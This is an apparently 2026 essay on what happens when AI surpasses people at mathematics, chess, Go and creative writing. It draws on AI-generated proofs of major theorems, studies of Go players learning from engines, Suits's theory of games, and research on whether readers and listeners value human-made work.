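AI has progressed fastest at generating mathematics and second fastest at verifying it. In August, a group of Claude agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote none of the mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement.

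Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can explain, referee or absorb them, creating a backlog at each of those stages. He calls this a move from *proof scarcity* to *proof abundance*. Journals, hiring committees and prizes all developed when proofs were scarce, and he would like them to give less prestige to being first and more to explaining and refereeing. His rule is that authors should publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In August he warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. The Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), and five days after its release it still lacked a complete human explanation.

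Exposition looks like the next stage AI could take over. The current faults in AI-written exposition are the kind that better models tend to fix, although Tao thinks a proof can also be too polished. When human authors struggle, they leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought. A model could presumably learn to mark the hard steps too, but it would have to identify which steps people find hard.

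Weinreich doubts that the later stages are a safe place for human work. After the Jacobian result, Tao published a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog and disclosed that he was reporting thoughts an AI had generated. Weinreich compares this to the way a novice can beat a chess grandmaster, by playing two at once and passing each one's moves to the other. He also thinks refereeing thousands of machine-written papers would be boring, and that people understand best what they have written themselves.

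He is right about the trick, but if the purpose of Tao's last two stages is for mathematicians to understand the subject, a machine can't complete them alone. It can write the textbook, but someone still has to learn from it. Like Heidari and Mohseni's argument, this leaves people plenty to do but doesn't show that anyone will pay as many of them to do it.

### Tsimerman's forecast and Klainerman's reply

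Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July. According to Klainerman, he ended his lecture at that month's congress by predicting that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. This belief led him to stop taking graduate students, because he couldn't see how to guarantee them a research career, and then to take leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

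Klainerman, who studies the equations of black holes, thinks it is irresponsible to make such a prediction so confidently to young mathematicians. In his view, proving theorems was never the main purpose of mathematics. He gives the example of polynomial equations, which can all be solved up to the fourth degree by formulas that use only arithmetic and roots. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of this kind exists for the fifth degree or above. Évariste Galois then explained why, by connecting each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman argues that AI may be good at producing proofs like Abel's, but that nothing so far shows it can come up with ideas like Galois's. He makes a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes result, which he finds technically impressive but of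 little use for understanding real fluids.

He wrote that in October, when he also called the complete automation of theorem proving "a prospect still far from today's reality". The Riemann proof came about a month later. "Far" now looks like a bad guess about timing, although the proof doesn't contradict him outright, since Alpöge guided the search. The proof settles little about the more important question of new concepts. It might contain an idea as fruitful as Galois's, or it might be an enormous assembly of known techniques, and outsiders can't tell which until somebody explains it.

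Better tests won't arrive soon either. Abouzaid and colleagues regard finding good conjectures and definitions as at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. Tsimerman's forecast and Klainerman's doubts therefore both concern an ability that nobody has properly tested. AI's record on tested abilities favours Tsimerman, because several of them looked safe from AI only months before it acquired them.

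Even if Klainerman is right, very few mathematicians have ever done what Galois did. Klainerman himself says that doctoral students usually begin by understanding and extending other people's work, and that AI can now do much of this for them. His reply is therefore more reassuring about the future of mathematics than about a first-year student's thesis. He would welcome a machine that handled the proofs. His own work with colleagues on the stability of black holes takes well over two thousand pages, and he most wants a shorter proof that shows why the result is true. A student would first have to learn to recognize such a proof.

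### Priority, jobs and interest

If AI solves a problem before the mathematician working on it does, the mathematician loses the credit for being first, but may still have a salary and enjoy mathematics. People who wrote about the events of 2026 often didn't distinguish between losing credit, income and enjoyment.

Aaronson is less bothered than one might expect about not being the first to solve a problem. In 2016 he asked how efficiently one can learn the properties of an unknown quantum state. In the summer of 2026 four researchers came much closer to an answer, and said that ChatGPT had generated the main ideas. Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that he would be "very happy to know the answer to this one, with or without AI". It is harder for people still building a reputation to be so relaxed. One commenter on his post complained that an AI company had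 used up a problem that would have been an excellent training project for a student. Duminil-Copin warns that mathematicians may stop sharing unfinished ideas if they fear that a company will complete them first, which would hurt even those who don't care about credit.

Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, about 150 students, postdocs and professors attended a meeting in Berkeley about jobs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, told them, "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist." He said it might also be very different from what they expected. The audience was angry and kept interrupting. Ono's company sells AI for mathematics, but Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in the field, fears the same outcome. He asks how mathematicians could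 justify public funding if universities could generate papers without them.

So far the evidence about jobs consists mainly of warnings and individual decisions like Tsimerman's. More than 100 mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and by late September it had about 700 members. About 8,000 people had endorsed a statement by Fields Medallists about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. These numbers measure alarm, and don't show how many departments have cut posts. Any fall in doctoral applications caused by the autumn's results would first appear among applicants for 2027 entry. Teaching also pays for many mathematicians' posts, and a machine that proves theorems doesn't by itself remove the need for teachers.

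Some mathematicians have lost a source of direction even though their jobs are not under threat. Yates compares the Riemann proof to waking up and finding that a mountain he had always seen from his bedroom window had vanished. Alpöge, who helped with the proof, described "a loss of a principal guiding light", though he also expects something far greater to follow. A famous open problem gives people a direction to work in for decades, and they lose that direction whether a person or a machine solves the problem. AI makes the loss worse by solving so many of these problems at once.

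Aaronson responded by asking what he had valued in the first place. In August he called 2026 "pretty clearly" the last year of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science as people had known it. In September, after the Navier–Stokes result, he added that if he proved another theorem, he didn't expect it to be "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He had largely chosen teaching over keeping up with the news. He spent part of the summer at Epsilon Camp, explaining theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds with pencils, whiteboards and protractors. The children knew that AI could already solve nearly all the puzzles better than they could, but they shouted out answers anyway. He wondered whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP, the most famous question in his field, if it meant the end of mathematics as something people pass on to curious children.

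The camp is good evidence that being outperformed doesn't destroy interest, at least in children who love puzzles and don't yet have to earn a living. Aaronson himself has a professor's salary. A graduate who stays interested but can't find a post could still do mathematics in the evenings, though few people could follow a 250,000-page proof in their spare time.

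## Chess, Go and sport after machines became better

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Chess players have been in much the same position as the children at Aaronson's camp ever since. Go players joined them in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Chess now provides 29 years of evidence, and Go ten, about what people do once a machine has overtaken them. This evidence applies to the cancer student only to the extent that a doctorate resembles a game.

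### What a game is

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that nobody could state conditions that all games, and only games, satisfy. Bernard Suits tried to do so in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. In his half of *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, the philosopher Thomas Hurka defends Suits's definition and applies it to several sports. It has three parts:

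- The *prelusory goal* is something a person could describe and achieve without the game. In golf it is getting a ball into a hole, and in a 200-metre race it is crossing a line before the others.
- The *constitutive rules* forbid the easiest ways of achieving that goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a sprinter may not cut across the infield.
- The *lusory attitude* is the player's willingness to accept those rules because they make the activity possible.

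The attitude separates players from people who merely lack good equipment. In Hurka's example, a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game. He would be playing one if he bought the machine but left it in the barn because he enjoyed the challenge of the scythe. Suits summarizes his definition of game-playing as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

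Winning a game is a different goal from its prelusory goal, which in golf is getting the ball into the hole. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits points out that nobody can describe winning except in terms of the game. A machine that dropped a ball into every hole on the course would achieve the prelusory goal, but it would not have beaten anyone at golf.

On Suits's account, a better machine can't make a game pointless, because every game already depends on the players agreeing not to use an easier method, and the machine is one more such method. Cars had been faster than runners for about eighty years when 55 people finished the first New York City Marathon in 1970. More than 55,000 finished the 2024 race.

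The argument applies only to people who want to play. Someone who wanted to be the strongest chess player, human or machine, did lose that chance. The argument also doesn't apply to work whose obstacles nobody chose. Tumours are hard to see in images whether or not anyone enjoys looking for them, so most cancer researchers would much rather have a machine that finds them, just as the farmer would rather have the harvester.

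### Suits's worry

Suits thought that in a utopia where machines supplied everything, playing games would be the only thing left to do. By his definition, even a carpenter and a scientist there would be playing games. The carpenter builds houses, although he could order them telepathically, because building them takes more skill. The scientist investigates questions and refuses to look up the answers, which the computers already have.

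At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which this fails. People begin to tell themselves that handmade houses are better than the computers' houses and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. They persuade others, come to see the computers as enemies and ban them. Eventually, everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for human survival. The Grasshopper fears that most people wouldn't think their lives worth living if they believed they were only playing games.

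Mitchell complains in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that scholars of games usually quote the book's definition of a game and engage with little else in it. For anyone choosing a long project, the ending may be more useful than the definition. The ending is only a parable, but people who love their work have a motive to exaggerate how much others need it. A student who expects AI to write a better thesis could ask whether they would still write theirs if they had to call it a game. The amateur pianist could probably say yes to the same question about playing the piano.

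### Why difficult games are worth playing

Hurka argues that playing a good game is valuable for its own sake, though he doesn't accept that games are the supreme good. Getting a ball into a hole is unimportant in itself, so any value in golf must come from the process. He thinks the process is valuable because it is difficult, a view that his former student Gwen Bradford later developed into her account of achievement.

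Hurka uses a deliberately artificial model to show how difficulty could add value. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal they achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth seven units. The total rises to 17 if four of the goals are means to two others, two for each, and those two are means to the seventh. The first four are then worth one unit each, the next two are worth three units each, and the last is worth seven. A well-planned chess win has this kind of structure, while throwing rock in rock-paper-scissors doesn't. The total is the same whether or not there is a stronger player elsewhere, human or machine.

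Hurka's second source of value is loving a good thing for what makes it good. A golfer who plays purely for money may overcome the same difficulties as an amateur but doesn't love them for their own sake.

In his reply, John Tasioulas argues that play, rather than achievement, is the primary good of games. Nguyen, in *Defending Games*, thinks that struggling against obstacles can be worthwhile for several reasons, including aesthetic experience, education and fitness. A stronger machine doesn't remove any of these kinds of value, so the disagreement hardly matters here, though it would matter to someone who is bad at chess and wants to know whether to continue.

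### Chess since Deep Blue

People kept playing chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, opened in 2007 and passed 100 million members in December 2022. By then, a free program on a phone could beat any human. Members are registered accounts, so the number of regular players is much smaller.

Audiences grew too. The New York Times reported in September 2020 that people had watched 41.2 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch from March to August, four times as many as in the previous six months. The pandemic explains much of that, and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* attracted more players that autumn. Chess engines may have helped a little, because broadcasts can now use them to show beginners who is winning. A game can therefore become much more popular a generation after machines became better at it than people, though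 none of this proves that engines made chess popular.

The evidence on earnings is less encouraging. In 1990 Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played their world championship match for $3 million (about $7 million in 2024 prices). In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million. The comparison exaggerates the decline, because the 1990 match was the fifth between two famous rivals, and there is no evidence that Deep Blue caused the decline. Still, the world championship is no more lucrative than it was before machines became better, even with a hundred million online chess accounts. Most grandmasters can't live on prizes alone, and many also coach, write or stream.

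Engines have also damaged the game in some ways. Leading players use them to prepare openings, sometimes more than twenty moves deep, and then have to memorize the analysis, so a game can be half over before either player has to think of a move. All 12 regular games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn, and many people blamed preparation. But five of the 14 games in the 2024 match had a winner, so engines haven't made draws inevitable.

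Players' styles may also have become more alike. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed chess experts, and 60% agreed that intensive reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. The survey collected opinions rather than measuring style, and the paper is about AI models designed to preserve individual styles.

Some players responded by changing the rules. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row, which gives 960 possible starting positions and makes memorized openings nearly useless. Magnus Carlsen, who had chosen not to defend his world title, helped launch an international series of these games in 2025 under the name Freestyle Chess. In Suits's terms, engine preparation had removed an obstacle that players wanted, so they added another.

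Cheating is harder to deal with. In July 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. He admitted cheating, and the international federation later banned him for six years. Organizers can search players and delay broadcasts, but in online games they can't see whether someone has a second screen next to the keyboard. The rule that players must think for themselves used to need little enforcement, because no outside help was both so good and so easy to hide.

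### Go since AlphaGo

Just after losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said the program had made him realize "that I must study Go more". He retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with the Korean Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason.

His recent remarks are more cheerful. 연's *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (2026, roughly "I lost my job to AI too") reports that in August 2026 he said he too had lost his job to AI and there was no need to panic. By then he was a specially appointed professor at UNIST, a South Korean university. Lee Yoon-seo's *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (2026) nonetheless describes him as living an "unemployed" life.

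Lee Sedol also thinks that human players have improved enormously. He called the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's best player, one of "heaven and earth" (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화*, "AI's advance since AlphaGo"). Shin was still a teenager when AlphaGo won in 2016, and he has built most of his career since then. In July 2026 he beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by two games to one, according to *역시 신공지능!* (2026) in the Seoul daily 서울신문. He received a two-stone handicap, so the result doesn't mean that people have caught up. But the machines' superiority evidently hasn't made the game pointless for him, although it seems to have done so for Lee.

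In February 2016, a month before the AlphaGo match, IGF's *Go Population Survey* (2016) asked national associations how many players they had. By their estimates, about 46 million people knew how to play Go and about 20 million were active. Some of the answers were rough guesses, so even a large change since then could be hard to detect.

In Japan, 1.0% of people aged 15 to 79 played Go at least once in 2025, and 4.2% played shogi, or Japanese chess, according to the Japan Productivity Center's leisure survey, *レジャー白書2026* (2026). The Go figure represents only about 33 of the 3,279 respondents. But a program beat one of shogi's leading title-holders in 2017, a year after AlphaGo's victory in Go, so the existence of stronger machines can't explain why about four times as many people play shogi.

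Go's institutions have money problems. In June 2025 a reform committee of Japan's main Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, warned that if the association's deficits continued, it would struggle to keep enough working capital. In South Korea private sponsorship has been shrinking, according to *바둑에 9년간 300억 정부 예산 투입* ("30 billion won of state money for Go over nine years"; 정, 2026). The government gave the two main Go organizations 26.15 billion won between 2019 and 2026, under a law that a professional player had introduced as a member of parliament. In 2024 it cut the yearly amount by 60%, then raised it to a record in 2025. These cases show that professionals can depend on sponsors and politicians even when the game is as good as ever. AI may have contributed to the money problems, but neither account shows that it did.

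### Did players learn from the machines?

Records exist of nearly every important professional Go game, so researchers can check whether players got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

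For each position, the Go program KataGo selected its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's move. The professional's move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so it scores 97 if it gives a 49% chance of winning and KataGo's move gives 52%. Average quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

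Shin and colleagues also looked for the *novel move* in each game, the first move to produce a sequence not found in earlier recorded games. It tended to come earlier in the game after AlphaGo. The table uses their regression to compare the average quality of moves, in percentage points of winning chance, with that of moves that weren't novel before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
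|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals used to lose about 0.6 points of winning chance on average when they left known sequences, but only about 0.1 after machines became better. Their ordinary moves also improved slightly. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the small improvements add up to roughly 18 points of winning chance.

Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorized KataGo's moves. About 40% of human moves matched the program's choice, but the rest showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21, as did the quality of replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the historical record, so that moves copied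 from those games would no longer count as new.

These tests make pure memorization unlikely. They don't prove that AI caused all of the improvement, because every professional gained access to it at about the same time, leaving no comparable group without it. An engine of the kind players train with also scored the moves, so a general shift towards the engines' style would raise players' scores even where their moves differed from the engine's.

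*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures the complexity of professional games from 1980 to 2026 by how strongly the unresolved areas of the board depend on one another, which it calls *strategic tension*. Tension began rising after 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than professionals, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a high level. AlphaGo therefore can't have started the rise, though it may have accelerated it. In positions where either side could still win, professionals made errors on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of AI programs.

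Cerioli and colleagues also cite research that found Go players converging on fewer patterns after AI. Play can still become more novel, since if every professional adopts the same new opening, their games will differ from those of 1990 while closely resembling one another. In 서울신문's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다* ("The future of AI and humans depends on coexistence") (2026), Shin Jin-seo warns against simply memorizing the moves AI recommends. He uses AI to find opponents' weaknesses and says players should work things out in their own way.

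The benefits may go mainly to people who are already good. Lee Sedol said in July 2026 that AI had widened the gap between Go players because the top ones use it best, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) ("Lee Sedol, ten years after the AlphaGo match"). There is only weak evidence that ordinary chess players learn from AI. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) sampled 3,000 people who had played a bot on the website Lichess and tested whether analysing those games with AI improved their play against humans. The total number of games they analysed made no clear difference. Analysing losses was associated with slightly better play, but this was statistically significant in only one of two models.

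A cancer researcher would find it harder to learn from AI in this way. KataGo can evaluate a move within seconds, and a Go professional can try the idea again in the next game. It may take years to find out whether a research decision, such as which patients to include in a study, was right.

### Who pays for the result, and who for the contest

Chess and Go still have professionals because somebody pays to see people compete. Two engines can play a better game than any two humans, but far fewer people want to watch it. Patients, by contrast, mainly want correct scan results, and people who cross a bridge, take a drug or use a theorem to secure a network want something that works.

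So the history of chess is weak evidence about whether people will pay for human research. It would be more relevant if many readers or customers valued human work for its own sake, which is more plausible for a novel than for a diagnosis.

Even a successful game supports few careers. Only about 2,000 people have ever become chess grandmasters, and many of them need other income. The 日本棋院 (Nihon Ki-in), a Japanese Go association, was training about 60 aspiring professionals in fiscal 2024, and one of its routes into the profession admits one person a year. UNESCO counted the equivalent of nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018. If research survived only as a spectator sport, almost all of them would need other work.

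The work would also lose some of its value for those who carried on. Hurka argues that an activity that produces something good is better in itself, as well as more useful, than an equally difficult one that doesn't. He thinks people should admire Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela for this reason. In a world where pressing a button cures disease, someone could go through every step of a doctor's work as a game. They would have the difficulty but not the further value of curing anyone.

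Like Lederman, Hurka thinks such a world could still be better on balance. But his argument means the cancer student can't answer the fear of redundancy merely by pointing to chess, because chess players weren't helping patients and so had no such good to lose when Deep Blue won.

### Research and engineering as games

Some parts of this work are already games. The table gives examples of what people could keep and what they would lose.

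| Work | As a contest or hobby | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Timed problems whose answers the organizers know | Finding out something nobody knew |
| Designing diagnostic algorithms | A competition on a fixed set of public scans | Patients who benefit, and the choice of question |
| Writing software | Programming contests, or small programs for friends | Most of the users who depend on it |
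| Building bridges | Model bridges that judges load until they break | Anyone who needs to cross |

Contests suit work that has a clear score and takes hours or days, but not the rest of research. Much of a doctorate is finding out which question is worth asking, and organizers usually have to settle that before a contest can begin. Hobbies allow more freedom, at least for people who don't need a hospital's data, as the cancer student does.

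Mathematics has been a public contest before. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other 30 problems, and Tartaglia won because he had worked out how to solve certain cubic equations. He kept his method secret because it gave him an advantage in such contests. The solution was not published until 1545, in a book by Gerolamo Cardano. If researchers competed mainly for rank, they would again have a reason to hide what they knew, whereas people who need a result benefit when researchers share it.

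Machines are also much harder to exclude from long projects. Organizers can search chess players and watch them throughout a game, but nobody could watch a student for the five years of a doctorate, or a novelist who works alone at home. A short mathematics contest could remain a test of unaided human skill, but a university would have to take a student's word that a thesis was done without AI.

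## Writing and art made for human readers and audiences

Readers who want a book by a human have to take the author's word for it, just as a university does with a thesis. Suppose someone starts a novel in January 2027 and expects to finish it at the end of 2030. Its chances of finding an audience depend on whether readers can tell it from AI fiction, which they prefer when they don't know who wrote each, and whether knowing the author changes what they buy. Someone might prefer the AI story in a blind test but still refuse to buy it after learning that AI wrote it.

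### Telling AI work from human work

Hardly anyone can tell AI music from human music. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries and gave them a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 97% failed. If failing meant getting at least one song wrong, about 87.5% of people guessing at random would have failed. The listeners did worse, perhaps because they had firm but mistaken ideas about what AI music sounds like. Deezer licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in such results.

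People also misjudge what they already listen to. In this year's survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% brought at least one such track with them. The two figures come from different groups of people, and one track is a small part of a large library.

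Readers of short fiction have similar trouble. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on his blog and asked visitors which ones a machine had written. They couldn't reliably tell, and they preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The quiz was informal, but controlled experiments have had similar results.

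Software is better at detecting some kinds of AI text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), the detector Pangram caught 97% of the passages that chatbots wrote from instructions and a few examples. It caught only 3% of the passages ChatGPT wrote after the researchers had *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

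*Beauty Is Human* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that readers will recognize a novel as human work by its quality. When pictures had no labels, people tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, whether a person or an AI had made them, so they could mistake a very good AI picture for human work and fail to recognize a dull human one.

### What people prefer without labels

The fine-tuning experiment is also the best blind comparison with professional-level writers. The human writers were 28 people with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, mostly from leading American programmes. They and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then made 10,920 judgements between pairs of passages, without knowing who had written them. No writer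 judged their own work.

The table gives the writing quality results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI passage, and a ratio below 1 means they favoured the human one.

| Readers | AI with instructions and examples | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | 0.13 | 1.87 (chose AI about 58% of the time) |
| General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 (chose AI about 70% of the time) |

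The trained writers strongly preferred human prose until the AI was fine-tuned, which cost a median of $81 per author, including generating the text. General readers preferred the AI passages both before and after fine-tuning, though they agreed very little with one another. In interviews for a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), expert writers described something like an identity crisis when they learned they had picked the AI's work.

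This result is bad for novelists, but it covers only 450-word passages, which don't need a plot. The human writers were also imitating other people's voices, and might have written better in their own. On the other hand, the models dated from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. First-time novelists have one protection, because a model can't be trained on their previous books if they have none.

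Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six complete stories, three by people and three by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, and liked them most when they wrongly believed that a person had written them, as Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports. With only three stories on each side, the study can't show that AI stories are better in general, however many people read them. One weak human story could account for a 6% gap. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had only 20 people compare two ChatGPT stories with a single story by Alberto Moravia, and they slightly preferred the AI ones.

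### What a label changes

Telling people that AI wrote something usually makes them like it less. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found no meaningful effect when they first tested this, in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023). Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people and finds a consistent penalty, even when AI only helped a human author. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. Readers found the writing less authentic. Giving the AI a name and a gender didn't reliably reduce the penalty, and neither did having people first read about how capable machines are, according to PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

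Unlike some other experiments, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that author labels made no reliable difference to how much readers enjoyed a story or how willing they were to recommend it. The 254 participants read a story of about 200 words that was labelled as human, labelled as AI or given no author. With roughly 85 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 6% penalty for the AI label.

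A 6% penalty is about as large as the advantage that Sears and Weisberg's readers gave to AI stories. The studies used different stories and scales, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but labeling a good AI story as AI-written might do little more than lower its rating to that of a human one.

Readers' payments matter more to a working novelist than their ratings. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) measured how much readers would pay for a story. They had GPT-4 write one in the style of the American author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 people. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from ChatGPT. The story broke off in the middle, and readers said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

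People who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear drop. But their offers for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents from those of other readers, and they were willing to work about as long for it. The label made no significant difference to the offers even among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing.

Abel and Johnson's result is the strongest evidence that people who say they prefer human work may not act on that preference. But the readers were already halfway through the story and wanted to know what happened. Choosing a $15 novel in a shop is a different decision, and Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their result may not extend to whether people start an AI story. People also buy books to give away or to be seen reading, and a private payment of a few cents doesn't reflect those motives.

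Better evidence may come soon from music. In the latest survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music. Deezer has promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results, and the share of users who turn it on will be more informative than the survey.

### The market for books and music

Readers on Amazon have been choosing between human and AI novels for several years, usually without knowing it. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, ran their full texts through the AI-text detector Pangram, and matched the books to daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. The table covers pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

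| Share of the text detected as AI | Books | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with a lot of AI text earned about half as much on average as books with none. Some still did extremely well, and the most successful sold 80,431 copies in a year and took in $643,000 before Amazon's share. Books with a lot of AI text made up almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 but about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

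The larger problem for human authors is the number of books. In three years, the number of sampled titles selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold. Some of that gap arises because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it accumulated older titles, and most novels sell best when they are new. In a fairer comparison, which uses only each book's launch period, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven for books with no detected AI text.

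The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue from those books rose by 35%. AI reached this group of genres latest and least, which the study treats as a sign that AI caused the falls elsewhere. This is suggestive, but fantasy also had a separate boom in those years. Pangram may also have missed some AI text, as it did with the fine-tuned passages, so some books classed as human may have been partly written by AI. The figures cover only self-published genre fiction on one website, so they don't show what happened to literary novels from established publishers.

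Figures for revenue per book also don't show how much each author earns. Writers' incomes were falling long before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so later falls might have happened without it. In surveys for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, British authors who spent most of their working time on writing earned a median of £12,330 from it in 2006 and £7,000 in 2022.

Publishers haven't settled on a rule for how much AI use to accept. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated. Less blatant cases are harder to judge, and the publishing journalist Jane Friedman said in Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that publishers and agents are trying to work out how much AI assistance would lose them more money than they stand to make. In 2023 Amazon began requiring self-publishers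 to tell the company about AI-generated text, but it didn't require them to tell readers.

AI-generated music can be uploaded in large volumes without attracting much of an audience. Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). By October the figure was nearly 90,000. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, including plays by bots, and in 2025 up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent attempts to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be under half a percent of all plays. But Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so these figures don't measure what people would choose if the service offered AI and human music equally.

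A study commissioned by CISAC, an international body that represents creators' rights societies, forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. CISAC has a stake in the result, and listening figures on Deezer so far don't match the forecast.

### Why human origin might keep its value

The value of some works depends on who made them. A wedding speech by the bride's oldest friend and a memoir of a war both lose most of their point if nobody lived through what they describe. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 81% of those who said they would pay more for human writing thought it more meaningful, and 64% cared about writers' livelihoods. Fiction can also communicate a person's experience. A reader who finds their private shame described in a novel may be comforted that somebody else has felt it. A machine's description can't comfort them in the same way, at least if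 they believe the machine has never felt anything.

An artist's life and reputation also help to sell the work. Cowen expects human origin and personality to keep attracting buyers. The London show *ABBA Voyage* has drawn large audiences since 2022 to watch digital figures sing with a live band. The audience accepts the figures because four real people made the songs famous. Fans will pay to be in the same room as a singer, much as spectators prefer human chess players to stronger engines. Few novelists can fill a hall, so concerts protect musicians more than writers. But readers don't always need to know an author's life story. Elena Ferrante has sold millions of books under a pseudonym, though her readers assume a person wrote them.

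All of this requires buyers to know that a person made the work, and at present they often can't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) looks at Amazon reviews in which readers suspect AI use without any label to go on. A novelist who has never used AI can face that suspicion and has no easy way to disprove it. Established authors are in a better position than beginners, because a good novel published before 2022 is evidence of what they can do without AI.

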